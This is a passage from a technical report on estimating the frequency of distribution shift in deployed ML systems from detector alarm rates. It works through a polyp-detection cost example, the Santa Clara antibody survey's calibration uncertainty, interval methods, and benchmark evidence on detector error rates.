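The model's outline of a polyp counts as right if its intersection over union with the correct outline exceeds 0.5, meaning that the two outlines share more than half of the total area they cover. The model was right on 87% of familiar test images. On images from three other collections, it was right on 74% (EndoCV2020), 71% (CVC-Clinic) and 33% (Etis-Larib).

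Suppose the estimated shift frequency is 30%. If the shifted images resemble Etis-Larib, the expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.33, or about 0.71. If they resemble EndoCV2020, it is about 0.83. A hospital that requires an accuracy of at least 0.8 would withdraw the system in the first case and keep it in the second, even though the estimated shift frequency is the same.

At this frequency, uncertainty about the kind of shift affects expected accuracy more than a sizeable error in p does. An error of 0.1 in p changes expected accuracy by 0.054 for images like Etis-Larib and by 0.013 for images like EndoCV2020. Mistaking one collection for the other changes it by 0.12. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest that developers who have no shifted images can make some, for example by adding noise to familiar images, but accuracy on these may differ from accuracy on the shifts that occur in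 use.

Across all five datasets, the tree's accuracy estimates were typically off by 0.01 to 0.1. The baseline for comparison was the usual practice of assuming that accuracy in deployment equals accuracy on familiar validation images. The tree was generally no better than this baseline when shift was rare, but when shift was common, its error was often smaller by a factor of ten or more. One exception was Office-Home, where the model classified shifted product photographs nearly as well as familiar images (30% accuracy against 40%) but reached only 11% to 13% on the other shifted sets. The tree predicted low accuracy on all the shifted sets.

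### Adding alarms and costs

A second tree places the detector's output between the two steps. An image is shifted or familiar, the detector raises an alarm or does not, and the model is right or wrong. That makes eight paths, and the model's accuracy can depend on both the shift and the alarm. In the polyp system, an alarm sends the image to a clinician, so the model's mistake then does no harm.

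Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues assign each outcome a cost per patient. The endoscopy costs $635 for every patient, and a missed polyp adds $6,100 in lifetime costs. Manual review costs more than a correct automatic detection because clinicians miss polyps too. They subtract $50 when the model would have been wrong, since the image is then useful for further training. They drew largely on American clinical figures but present the costs as an illustration.

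The table applies these costs to the 30% example, with each image treated as one patient and assumed rates of TPR = 0.75 and FPR = 0.25. These rates are consistent with the best polyp detector's balanced accuracy of 0.75. Another assumption is that alarms are unrelated to the model's mistakes within the shifted images and within the familiar ones.

| Outcome | Cost | Share if shift resembles Etis-Larib | Share if shift resembles EndoCV2020 |
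|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm, model right | $635 | 48% | 51% |
| No alarm, model wrong | $6,735 | 12% | 9% |
| Alarm, model would be wrong | $1,905 | 17% | 8% |
| Alarm, model would be right | $1,955 | 23% | 32% |
| Average cost with detector | | $1,877 | $1,694 |
| Average cost without detector | | $2,416 | $1,666 |

The detector saves $539 per patient if the shift is like Etis-Larib, but raises the cost per patient by $28 if it is like EndoCV2020. Reviewing images costs less than trusting the model only when the model would be wrong on more than about 21% of them. It is wrong on 67% of Etis-Larib images and 26% of EndoCV2020 images, so reviewing either is worthwhile, but reviewing EndoCV2020 images saves less than the false alarms on familiar images cost.

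The study sets the maximum tolerable cost at $1,925, the cost of having a clinician review every image. Above that, the hospital would do better without the model. In the study's simulations, the system exceeded this limit at a shift frequency of about 0.4 without a detector and about 0.9 with one.

These crossing points depend on the mix of shifts. Without a detector, the cost is $635 + $6,100 × (1 − accuracy), which exceeds $1,925 once accuracy falls below 0.79. Accuracy falls that low at a shift frequency of 15% if the shifted images are like Etis-Larib, and 63% if they are like EndoCV2020. With the detector assumed in the table, the corresponding frequencies are 35% and 81%. An operator who used 0.4 as a general alarm level could therefore run a system at a loss for a long time.

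Estimated and true costs were close for the system with a detector, but for the system without one, the estimate was much lower than the true cost when shift was frequent. A wrong value of A_S could produce this pattern. Suppose 90% of images are shifted and resemble Etis-Larib, but the developers measured A_S on EndoCV2020. Without a detector, they would expect a cost of $2,142 but incur $4,393. With the detector from the table, they would expect $1,966 but incur $2,515. The gap is smaller with the detector because clinicians review three quarters of the shifted images, and the cost of review hardly depends on the model's accuracy.

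Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also use the tree to decide what to improve first, and conclude that improving the detector reduces cost more than improving the classifier by the same amount. The ranking can reverse when shift is less common. In the table's Etis-Larib case, raising the detector's accuracy by one percentage point on both kinds of image saves about $12 per patient, while raising the model's accuracy by one point on both saves about $36. If 90% of images were shifted, the detector improvement would save $26 and the model improvement $18.

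### What an alarm should track

The cost table gives reason to question the detector's purpose, because some alarms flag shifted images that the model would have outlined correctly, and some of the costliest mistakes occur on familiar images that raise no alarm.

*OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, a position paper from the same group as the polyp study, argues for using detectors to catch subtle covariate shifts that harm accuracy. It considers the usual benchmarks, which test for new categories, a waste of the technique. It reasons that a detector measures how well the training data support an input, and that a network cannot predict reliably without such support. In the group's polyp analysis, using detectors this way cut expected costs per patient by "upwards of 40%". For Etis-Larib images, the detector in the table saves 22% at a shift frequency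 of 30% and 43% at 90%.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that whether an input comes from the training distribution is only a proxy for whether the model gets it right. Like Zhu and colleagues, they would judge a monitor by how well it detects the model's errors, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. They prefer this partly because shift has no clear boundary. At three successive brightness settings, a classifier's accuracy on a set of small photographs fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. Someone has to choose the setting at which these images count as shifted, but no such choice is needed to tell whether a prediction is right.

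To test how well detecting shift substitutes for detecting a model's errors, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect shift detector, which was possible because they knew where every image came from. They tested it in 54 scenarios, combining two network designs with 27 pairings of familiar and shifted images. The shifts included new classes, changed appearance and adversarial attacks. Even with new classes, where the model cannot be right, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most scenarios, because those errors were on familiar images. Under changed appearance and attacks, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct predictions. They conclude that good results on shift detection can give a false sense of safety.

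In the polyp example, a perfect shift detector would catch 69% of the model's errors if the shift resembled Etis-Larib and 46% if it resembled EndoCV2020. The average cost would be about $1,580 in both cases. A perfect error detector would reduce it to $1,006 for Etis-Larib and $850 for EndoCV2020.

Work on wireless networks shows that a detector's alarm rate can be a poor guide to how much a shift harms the model. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compares detectors set to a 5% false-alarm rate on a reference radio channel. A detector that monitors the model's internal activations flagged 59% of the time windows from an unfamiliar channel that barely affected the model's error. Another that monitors the inputs flagged 43% of windows from a harmless channel and only 13% from one that severely degraded performance. As a detector of harm on those two channels,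 the input monitor has a Youden's J of 0.13 − 0.43 = −0.30.

The choice of target also changes which detectors look best. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found in *ImageNet-OOD* that when the task is to detect failures, complex detectors once considered state of the art do about as well as the simple maximum softmax probability, or worse. Li et al. (2025), in *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*, criticize uncertainty-based detectors for equating uncertainty with being out-of-distribution. That may be an advantage for someone who wants to catch errors.

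### Reading a frequency as a risk

If alarms track shift, the estimated frequency measures how much of the deployment lies outside the conditions in which developers tested the model. It measures risk only when multiplied by the damage that shift does. For example, a deployment loses about five percentage points of accuracy if 10% of its images are like Etis-Larib's, or if 40% are like EndoCV2020's. Some risk remains even when the frequency is zero, because the polyp model is wrong on 13% of familiar images.

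Under Guérin and colleagues' definition, "positive" means that the model is wrong, so TPR is the probability of an alarm on an error and FPR is the probability of an alarm on a correct prediction. With these rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula could estimate the error rate directly, without A_S, but only if both rates stayed constant. For a detector that responds to shift, they change with the shift frequency.

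When 30% of images are shifted and resemble Etis-Larib, the detector in the table raises alarms on 59% of errors and 32% of correct predictions. When only 5% are shifted, those rates fall to 36% and 26%, because most errors are then on familiar images. An operator who calibrated at 30% and then monitored a stream with 5% would see an alarm rate of 27.5% and estimate an error rate of −16%, when the true rate is 16%. Judging monitors by the errors they catch is therefore sound when each alarm protects one decision, but when estimating the overall error rate from a shift-sensitive detector, it is safer to estimate p first and then use the event tree.

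The tree can also have more branches. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues propose dividing inputs into several bands of expected accuracy instead of only familiar and shifted, which would put shifts like Etis-Larib and EndoCV2020 in different bands. An operator would then need a frequency for each band, and the correction would have to use the detector's full confusion matrix. In *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) use no categories and instead predict the size of the model's error from the detector's score. They fitted a regression on artificially altered images and tested it on real shifts. On polyp images, it predicted intersection over union with an average error of 0.03.

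## The Santa Clara County antibody survey: rare events and imprecise error rates

Most of the calculations so far treat a detector's error rates as known, but developers estimate them from a limited number of calibration inputs. When shift is rare, the error in the estimated false-alarm rate can be as large as the frequency of shift. A survey of coronavirus antibodies in California had this problem in April 2020, and the dispute that followed led statisticians to work out how uncertain such estimates are.

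### Fifty positive tests

Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, tested 3,330 residents recruited through Facebook advertisements. Fifty people (1.5%) tested positive. After weighting the sample to match the county's population and correcting for test errors, the researchers estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. The implied fatality rate was 0.12% to 0.2%. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, point out that fatality estimates from places with outbreaks had ranged from 0.5% to 1%, so the survey made the disease look several times less deadly.

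The correction relied on a small set of negative controls, blood samples from before the pandemic. The manufacturer had tested 371 of them and found two false positives, and the researchers tested another 30 and found none. Together these gave a false-positive rate of 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 1.7%. About 17 of the survey's 50 positive results would be false at a rate of 0.5%, while a rate of 1.7% would be expected to produce about 57 false positives, more than all the positives the survey found.

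Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told The Stanford Daily that the true prevalence was obviously not zero, "but the data are consistent with zero." The county had 956 confirmed cases among about two million residents, so the prevalence was 0.05% or more, but a survey with 401 negative controls could not distinguish a prevalence that low from zero.

Later that month the researchers released a revision with far more validation data, in which the test gave 16 false positives among 3,324 negative controls and detected 130 of 157 known infections. Without the demographic weighting, the corrected prevalence was 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 1.8%. The journal version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), reports the same figures. Gelman analysed the revised data and got an interval from 0.3% to 2.4%. Both intervals allow for uncertainty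 in the test's error rates but rest on different assumptions about its source.

### How calibration error enters the variance

The Rogan–Gladen estimate depends on three measured proportions: the alarm rate t from n verdicts, FPR from m0 familiar calibration inputs, and TPR from m1 shifted ones. If the three sets of inputs are independent, the delta method approximates the estimate's variance as the sum of the three proportions' variances, each multiplied by the square of the estimate's slope with respect to that proportion.

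The slope with respect to t is 1/J. Differentiating with respect to FPR gives (t − TPR)/J², which simplifies to −(1 − p)/J because TPR − t = (1 − p)J. The slope with respect to TPR is −(t − FPR)/J², or −p/J. Each proportion x measured on m inputs has variance x(1 − x)/m, so

Var(p̂) = [t(1 − t)/n + (1 − p)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m0 + p² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m1] / J²

The first term is the sampling noise that remains when the error rates are known, and the other two come from calibration. As with the earlier biases, errors in FPR matter far more than errors in TPR when shift is rare.

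In the first version of the survey, the 401 negative controls account for 72% of the variance, the 3,330 residents for 27%, and the 122 positive controls for 1%. Testing more residents would therefore have helped much less than testing more negative controls. The revised validation data cut the standard error from 0.49 to 0.30 percentage points. With these data, the formula gives a 95% interval of 0.7% to 1.8%, the same as the researchers' own.

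The formula also shows that one of the original intervals was too narrow. Bendavid and colleagues used all the validation data then available and reported a weighted prevalence of 2.75%, plus or minus 0.74 percentage points. The negative controls alone imply an uncertainty of about 0.8 points, without counting the other two sources of uncertainty. Gelman and Carpenter write that the researchers applied the delta method incorrectly.

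### Intervals for small counts

Even a correct delta-method interval is unreliable when the calibration data contain only a few false positives. In *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021) simulated surveys with numbers close to those of the first Santa Clara version. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true prevalence only 90% of the time, and this share fell sharply with fewer negative controls. If the true false-positive rate is 0.5%, about one set of 401 controls in seven will contain no false positives. The estimated rate is then zero, and so is its term in the variance, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty about the false-positive rate. The Santa Clara researchers found no false positives in the 30 controls they tested themselves, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 9.5%.

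Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel proposed a simple remedy in 2014. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use it to correct scores when one language model grades the answers of another. For a detector, the calculation has three steps:

1. Add z²/2 alarms and z²/2 non-alarms to the trace, where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. This adds about two of each.
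2. Add one alarm and one non-alarm to the familiar calibration set, and the same to the shifted set. Recalculate t, FPR, TPR, J and p̂ from the enlarged counts.
3. Use these values in the interval

p̂ + d ± z · √Var(p̂), where d = 2z² · [p̂ · TPR(1 − TPR)/m1 − (1 − p̂) · FPR(1 − FPR)/m0]

The variance comes from the three-term formula above, with n, m0 and m1 also enlarged. The added counts prevent an estimated error rate of exactly zero, and d is a small adjustment to the centre. The method cuts off any part of the interval below 0 or above 1. The resulting interval is 0% to 2.1% for the first Santa Clara data and 0.7% to 1.9% for the revised data.

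In the simulations of Flor and colleagues, the older non-Bayesian intervals contained the true prevalence much too rarely, while the Lang–Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian one contained it about as often as intended. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with error rates of 10% and 30%, using 200 calibration examples and 1,000 test cases, and coverage stayed close to 95% at every true accuracy from 0 to 1. On human votes comparing chatbots, coverage was 95% to 99% for six models, but the estimates were still imprecise, with intervals 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

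Exact methods are slower but do not rely on a normal approximation. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) tests each possible prevalence with many plausible combinations of error rates, and keeps it in the interval if at least one combination makes the observed counts unsurprising. Ioannidis and his co-author Eran Bendavid had also worked on the original survey. With only the manufacturer's 371 negative controls, the interval included zero, and the paper could draw no strong conclusion about the lower limit. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) also finds the survey inconclusive.

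### Why Gelman's interval was wider

The basic model in Gelman's *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) has three unknowns, the prevalence and the test's two error rates. It uses three binomial counts: positive tests in the survey, false positives among the negative controls, and detections among the positive controls. Software weights each combination of the unknowns by how probable it makes those counts. Averaging over the error rates then gives a distribution for the prevalence that lies entirely between 0 and 1.

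This model pools the validation studies, so it assumes that the test had the same error rates in every laboratory. Gelman's resulting interval for the revised data is 0.7% to 1.9%, almost the same as the researchers' own. But the studies' results differed. Seven of the 13 sets of negative controls had no false positives in 2,412 samples. Four small sets had 11 false positives in 341 samples, compared with the one or two expected at the pooled rate. Gelman and Carpenter cite an analysis by the statistician Will Fithian, who found these results incompatible with a constant false-positive rate.

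A hierarchical model lets error rates vary between laboratories instead of assuming they are constant. The log odds of a laboratory's false-positive rate x, log(x/(1 − x)), follow a normal distribution whose mean and spread the model estimates. Detection rates vary in the same way. The model treats the Santa Clara laboratory's rates as another draw from these distributions, so the validation studies give evidence about its probable error rates but don't determine them exactly. The table shows how this changed Gelman's estimates.

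| Validation data | Assumption about error rates | 95% interval for prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| First version | Same in every laboratory | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| Revised version | Same in every laboratory | 0.7% to 1.9% |
| Revised version | Vary, with little restriction on how much | 0.2% to 16.8% |
| Revised version | Vary, but detection rates only moderately | 0.3% to 2.4% |

The model could reach a prevalence of 16.8%, even though only 1.5% of tests were positive, because the test's detection rate was so uncertain. Only three validation studies had measured that rate, with results of 92%, 73% and 71%. Three studies are too few to show how much a fourth might differ, so the model allowed for a detection rate in Santa Clara as low as 6%. If the test detected only 7% of infections and had a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a positive rate of 1.5% would imply a prevalence of about 15%.

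To rule out such cases, Gelman added an assumption that detection rates differ only moderately between laboratories, with about a two-thirds chance that a new laboratory's rate falls between 77% and 83%. That gave the interval of 0.3% to 2.4%. Gelman and Carpenter later restricted the variation in both error rates and got 0.1% to 2.1%. They found that these assumptions hardly affected the middle of the estimate but strongly affected its limits. They argue that any analysis of these data requires some such assumption, and that pooling amounts to the extreme assumption that laboratories do not differ at all.

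The usual 95% Bayesian interval could mislead an operator who wants to know whether any shift occurred. It leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, so its lower limit is always above zero, even when zero fits the data well. For the first Santa Clara data, this central interval runs from 0.1% to 1.9%. Gelman and Carpenter instead report the shortest interval that contains 95% of the probability, which runs from 0% to 1.8%.

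### Cameras in place of laboratories

The hierarchical model applies to detectors that run in several places. Suppose a company calibrates a detector on many cameras and finds that FPR averages 0.05 but varies between cameras with a standard deviation of 0.01. The FPR of a new camera is uncertain by that same standard deviation, so with J = 0.85, the estimated shift frequency is uncertain by ±2.3 percentage points. A million more inputs from the other cameras would not reduce this uncertainty.

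Calibrating on 1,000 familiar inputs from the new camera alone reduces the uncertainty to ±1.6 points. A hierarchical model that also uses data from the other cameras reduces it to about ±1.3 points. Both figures assume that the new camera's error rates stay the same after calibration.

If the FPR might be higher than estimated, the lower end of the interval for shift frequency could be zero, and if the TPR might be much lower than estimated, the upper end could be many times the estimated frequency. An operator who wants to show that shift occurred therefore needs many familiar calibration inputs to estimate the FPR precisely. Showing that shift was rare also requires evidence that the detector catches the kinds of shift that might occur.

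### The smallest detectable frequency

The detector in the first worked example has TPR = 0.90 and FPR = 0.05, and its trace of 10,000 verdicts contains 670 alarms. If these error rates are known exactly, the estimated frequency of shifted inputs is 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.4% to 2.6%. If the developers instead measured FPR on 1,000 familiar inputs and TPR on 100 shifted ones, the Lang–Reiczigel interval runs from 0.2% to 3.6%. Sampling error in the measured FPR accounts for 87% of the estimate's variance.

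A longer trace would barely help. When p is close to zero, the variance is approximately

FPR(1 − FPR) · (1/n + 1/m0) / J²

A longer trace shrinks the 1/n term but not the 1/m0 term. With 1,000 familiar calibration inputs, the estimate from even an infinitely long trace has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000)/0.85, or 0.81 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is ±1.6 points, so a shift frequency of 1% can't be distinguished from zero.

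The next table shows how many familiar inputs this detector would need if the trace is very long. The last column gives the lowest true frequency that would produce an estimate significantly above zero in 80% of cases. This is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for significance and 0.84 to allow for estimates that fall below the true value by chance.

| Familiar calibration inputs | 95% uncertainty near p = 0 | Smallest detectable frequency |
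|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.6 points | 2.3% |
| 2,500 | ±1.0 points | 1.4% |
| 5,200 | ±0.7 points | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | ±0.5 points | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | ±0.16 points | 0.23% |

A shorter trace requires more calibration inputs. Detecting a frequency of 1% takes about 10,000 familiar calibration inputs if the trace also has 10,000 verdicts. Halving the smallest detectable frequency takes four times as many calibration inputs and verdicts.

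A stricter alarm threshold can reduce uncertainty more than extra data can. Suppose it lowers FPR from 0.05 to 0.01 and TPR from 0.90 to 0.70. The uncertainty from 1,000 familiar inputs then falls from ±1.6 to ±0.9 points, even though the detector misses three times as many shifted inputs. But those 1,000 inputs would now produce only about ten false alarms, so a much stricter threshold would bring back the problem of very small counts.

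Averaging a month of daily estimates reduces sampling noise but not calibration error, because an operator who uses the same estimated FPR every day makes the same error every day. That error cancels when the operator compares two periods. The difference between the two estimates is (t₂ − t₁)/J, which depends on FPR only through J. With 100,000 verdicts in each period, a rise in the frequency of shift from 1% to 2% is almost eight standard errors, even if the level in either period is uncertain by 1.6 points. If FPR has not changed, the operator can therefore detect a change in frequency long before the calibration data can establish how common shift is.

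Comparing sites is harder because each site may need its own error rates. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by the scores that GPT-4.1 gave them and estimated the judge's error rates separately for each chatbot. When they used 10% of the human-labelled data for calibration, uncorrected scores gave exactly the right ranking in 86% of trials and corrected scores in only 46%. When they used 40%, uncorrected scores gave the right ranking in 61% of trials and corrected scores in 75%. Correcting several cameras separately could likewise rank them wrongly if each correction rests on a few dozen examples. Applying the same correction to every camera leaves the order of their alarm rates unchanged.

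### Dividing the calibration labels

Suppose an operator can afford m calibration inputs in total and has to choose how many should be familiar and how many shifted. Only two terms of the variance depend on the choice. Their sum has the form A/m0 + B/m1, where A = (1 − p)² · FPR(1 − FPR) and B = p² · TPR(1 − TPR). With m0 + m1 fixed, the sum is smallest when moving one input from one group to the other no longer changes it, which happens when A/m0² = B/m1². The best ratio is therefore

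m0/m1 = [(1 − p)/p] · √[FPR(1 − FPR) / (TPR(1 − TPR))]

At p = 0.02, TPR = 0.90 and FPR = 0.05, this is 49 × √(0.0475/0.09), or about 36 familiar inputs for each shifted one. Out of 1,000 inputs, 973 should be familiar and 27 shifted, which gives a calibration error of 0.82 percentage points. An even split gives an error of 1.12 points and would need almost 1,900 inputs to reduce the error to 0.82 points.

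Lee and colleagues give a simpler rule for when both error rates are small. In the terms used here, it sets the ratio to (1/t − 1) · √[FPR/(1 − TPR)], with the alarm rate t in place of the unknown shift frequency p. They first label a small pilot set, for example ten of each kind, to get rough error rates, and then use the rule to divide the rest of the budget. When shift is rare, false alarms make t much larger than p, so the rule results in too many shifted inputs. In the worked example, t is 0.067 and the ratio is about 10 to 1.

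The difference hardly matters for precision, since a ratio of 10 to 1 gives a calibration error of 0.84 points instead of 0.82. That ratio also limits the error if the operator guesses p wrong. If half of all inputs turn out to be shifted, the error from TPR alone is 3.4 points with 27 shifted examples and 1.8 with 92. The simpler rule is probably the better choice for an operator who does not know the shift frequency in advance.

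The same budget could instead go to labelling a random sample of deployment inputs. Lee and colleagues worked out when calibrating an imperfect judge gives a more precise estimate than direct labelling, assuming an unlimited supply of the judge's verdicts. For the detector in the example, calibration is more precise only if the shift frequency is between about 8% and 87%. At 2%, directly labelling 1,000 deployment inputs gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, about half that of the best calibration split. But this comparison assumes that every label costs the same. Familiar calibration inputs often cost almost nothing, because developers can set aside part of the original data before training. About 3,300 of these, with 100 shifted examples and a very long trace, would match the precision of 1,000 deployment labels.

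## Detector benchmarks: whether error rates hold across kinds of shift

More validation data narrowed the intervals in the Santa Clara survey, but that helps only if the test has the same error rates in the survey as in the validation studies. Likewise, a million calibration inputs give precise values of a detector's TPR and FPR for similar inputs, but the frequency estimate is still wrong if those rates are different in deployment. Most of the evidence on whether the rates differ comes from benchmarks, which compare detectors across models and datasets instead of following one detector over time.

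### The bias from wrong error rates

Suppose an operator assumes the rates TPR and FPR, but the true rates in deployment are TPR + ΔTPR and FPR + ΔFPR. The expected alarm rate is then

t = p · (TPR + ΔTPR) + (1 − p) · (FPR + ΔFPR)

Subtracting the assumed FPR leaves p · J + p · ΔTPR + (1 − p) · ΔFPR, where J also comes from the assumed rates. Dividing by J gives p plus a bias:

bias = [p · ΔTPR + (1 − p) · ΔFPR] / J

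This formula does not include the length of the trace, so collecting more verdicts does not reduce the bias. The table applies the formula to the detector with TPR = 0.90, FPR = 0.05 and J = 0.85.

| True shift frequency | Estimate if FPR rises to 0.07 | Estimate if TPR falls to 0.50 | Estimate if both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 7.2% | 2.6% | 4.9% |
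| 20% | 21.9% | 10.6% | 12.5% |

At a true frequency of 2%, a rise of two percentage points in FPR more than doubles the estimate. With 10,000 verdicts, an operator who still used the old FPR would report a 95% interval of 3.7% to 5.0%, well above the true value. TPR would have to fall by 40 points to nearly halve the estimate. Keeping the bias below a quarter of the true frequency would require FPR to stay within about 0.4 points of its calibrated value.

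The two errors can also cancel. At a true frequency of 5%, the estimate is almost exactly right even though both rates are badly wrong. An operator therefore cannot confirm the rates by checking the estimate against a single known frequency.

### Retraining the model

Many detectors compute their scores from the classifier they protect, so changing the classifier can change the error rates even when the incoming data stay the same. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured this effect in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, using 56 ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs with different training recipes. On each, they ran 21 detectors that don't require retraining the classifier.

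Only new classes count as shift in their study. The eight test sets fall into four categories. "Near" sets contain objects similar to ImageNet's, and "far" sets contain plants, textures and other less similar images. "Extreme" sets contain handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and "synthetic" sets simulate faults such as a failing sensor.

The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen shifted image as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 50%. The average AUROC across all detectors and test sets ranged from 70.6% for a model trained heavily on adversarial examples to 89.7% for one trained with AugMix, a method that mixes several distorted copies of each image.

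Detection tended to improve with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and declined slightly beyond that. MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, gave an accuracy of 77.6% and an AUROC of 84.1%. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, gave an accuracy of 78.6% and an AUROC of 79.7%. The most accurate model used a recipe that combines both with other techniques, and it reached an accuracy of 80.9% but an AUROC of 74.3%. Krumpl and colleagues found that these recipes compress the network's internal features and narrow the range of its confidence scores, so familiar and shifted images overlap more.

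An AUROC does not determine TPR and FPR at a given threshold, but assuming that familiar and shifted scores follow normal distributions with the same spread allows a rough conversion. At an FPR of 0.05, an AUROC of 89.7% would then mean a TPR of 0.56, and an AUROC of 74.3% would mean a TPR of 0.24. If an operator replaced the first model with the second and reset the threshold to keep FPR at 0.05, but left the old TPR in the formula, a true shift frequency of 2% would give an estimate of 0.7%.

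Krumpl and colleagues also divided the variance in AUROC among its sources. The category of shift accounted for 34%, the pairing of model and detector for 21%, the model alone for 10%, and the detector alone for 7%. When they left out the near sets, on which nearly every detector does poorly, the pairing's share rose to about a third. A detector's published TPR is therefore weak evidence of its TPR on another model.

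SCALE, which reshapes the network's activations before scoring, had the best average rank, but its results depended heavily on the training recipe. GRAM, which uses statistics of the features at several layers, was more stable, losing only 1.7 points of AUROC on average relative to the standard model. For frequency estimates, a slightly worse detector with stable error rates can be the better choice, because the formula can correct for a known low TPR but not for a TPR that has changed.

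The study is limited evidence about deployment because it covers one network design in detail, with a preliminary check on vision transformers, and compares separate models instead of one model over time. It does show that a detector's error rates have to be measured again after the model is retrained.

### What a classifier never learns

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no detector built from a classifier can catch nearly every kind of shift, because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. A classifier that distinguishes cars from trucks need not learn what separates a truck from a dog. If a dog shares the features it uses to recognize trucks, the classifier will label the dog a truck with high confidence.

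Some detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and these fail when the features overlap. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. The features it produced for pictures of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 54%, barely better than chance.

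Other detectors measure the classifier's uncertainty about the label, which is different from uncertainty about whether the input is familiar. A familiar photograph of a desk and a computer may have no single right label, so the classifier is unsure and the detector raises a false alarm. These detectors separated familiar ImageNet pictures with several valid labels from new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, classifiers were often confident about close-ups of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, and the detectors did about as well as chance on them.

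Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and shifted images, an advantage no real detector has, to find out how much of the error better scoring could remove. They used its remaining errors to estimate how much error is unavoidable for any detector using those features, though a more flexible classifier might have found differences that the linear one missed. Even with features from the largest model they tested, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 95% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes similar to ImageNet's.

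Keeping only the most informative directions in feature space raised the distance-based detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for one kind of shift made detection worse for others. Tuning a detector to the shifts in the calibration data can therefore widen the gap between its TPR on those data and its TPR in deployment.

The paper's headline figures are FPR95 values with familiar inputs as the positive class, so they are miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 0.05. The four uncertainty-based scores had an average FPR95 of more than 60% for image classifiers, and 95% to 96% for a language model on one dataset. For the maximum softmax probability, the average over 14 models and three image sets was 66.5%. In this report's terms, that is a TPR of 0.34 and a J of 0.29, so the correction multiplies errors in the alarm rate by about 3.5.

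The language result is worse. The model, BART, was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The shifted set, SNLI, has the same task but takes its sentences from image captions. Between 95% and 96% of the SNLI inputs raised no alarm, so TPR is between 0.04 and 0.05, about the same as FPR. This makes J approximately zero, so the alarm rate cannot be used to estimate how often such text occurs.

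Larger models help. On ImageNet-OOD, a detector based on the classifier's largest raw output had a true positive rate of 0.15 with a small ResNet-18 and 0.55 with the largest pre-trained model. The argument that some error must remain is convincing for a fixed set of features, but it doesn't establish how large that error will be for future models.

### Averages over kinds of input

A known TPR of 0.34 would be tolerable for estimating frequency if the trace were long enough. The greater difficulty is that TPR is seldom one number. If a share w_k of the shifted inputs belongs to kind k, and the detector catches that kind with probability TPR_k, then

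TPR = Σ w_k · TPR_k

The weights are the shares of each kind of shift in deployment, which the operator doesn't know. The weights in the calibration data reflect whatever examples the developers collected.

Substituting this sum into the estimator shows what happens when the weights differ. If FPR is correct, the expected estimate is

Σ p_k · J_k / J

where p_k is the frequency of kind k, J_k is TPR_k − FPR, and J is the value from calibration. Each kind is counted in proportion to how easily the detector catches it. Li and colleagues report results for one vision transformer on three sets of shifted images, with the largest raw output as the score. Suppose an operator calibrates on equal numbers from each set, and the true shift frequency is 2%:

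| Shifted images in deployment | TPR at FPR = 0.05 | J_k | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD only | 0.21 | 0.16 | 1.0% |
| iNaturalist only (plants and animals) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 1.7% |
| Textures only | 0.60 | 0.55 | 3.3% |
| Equal mixture | 0.38 | 0.33 | 2.0% |

A change in the mixture of shifts can also create a false trend. If 6% of inputs are shifted all year, but the shifted inputs change from textures to images like those in ImageNet-OOD, the estimate falls from 9.9% to 2.9%. The earlier advice that changes in frequency are easier to measure than levels therefore depends on both the mixture and the FPR staying stable.

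An operator who knows which kinds of shift could occur, but not their relative frequencies, can still report a range for the total frequency of shift. If the alarm rate is 6% and the FPR is 0.05, dividing the difference of 0.01 by the largest and smallest values of J_k (the detection rate for kind k minus the FPR), 0.55 and 0.16, gives a range of 1.8% to 6.3%, before sampling error. This range assumes that no other kind of shift occurs. A kind with J_k close to zero would add almost nothing to the alarm rate, however common it was.

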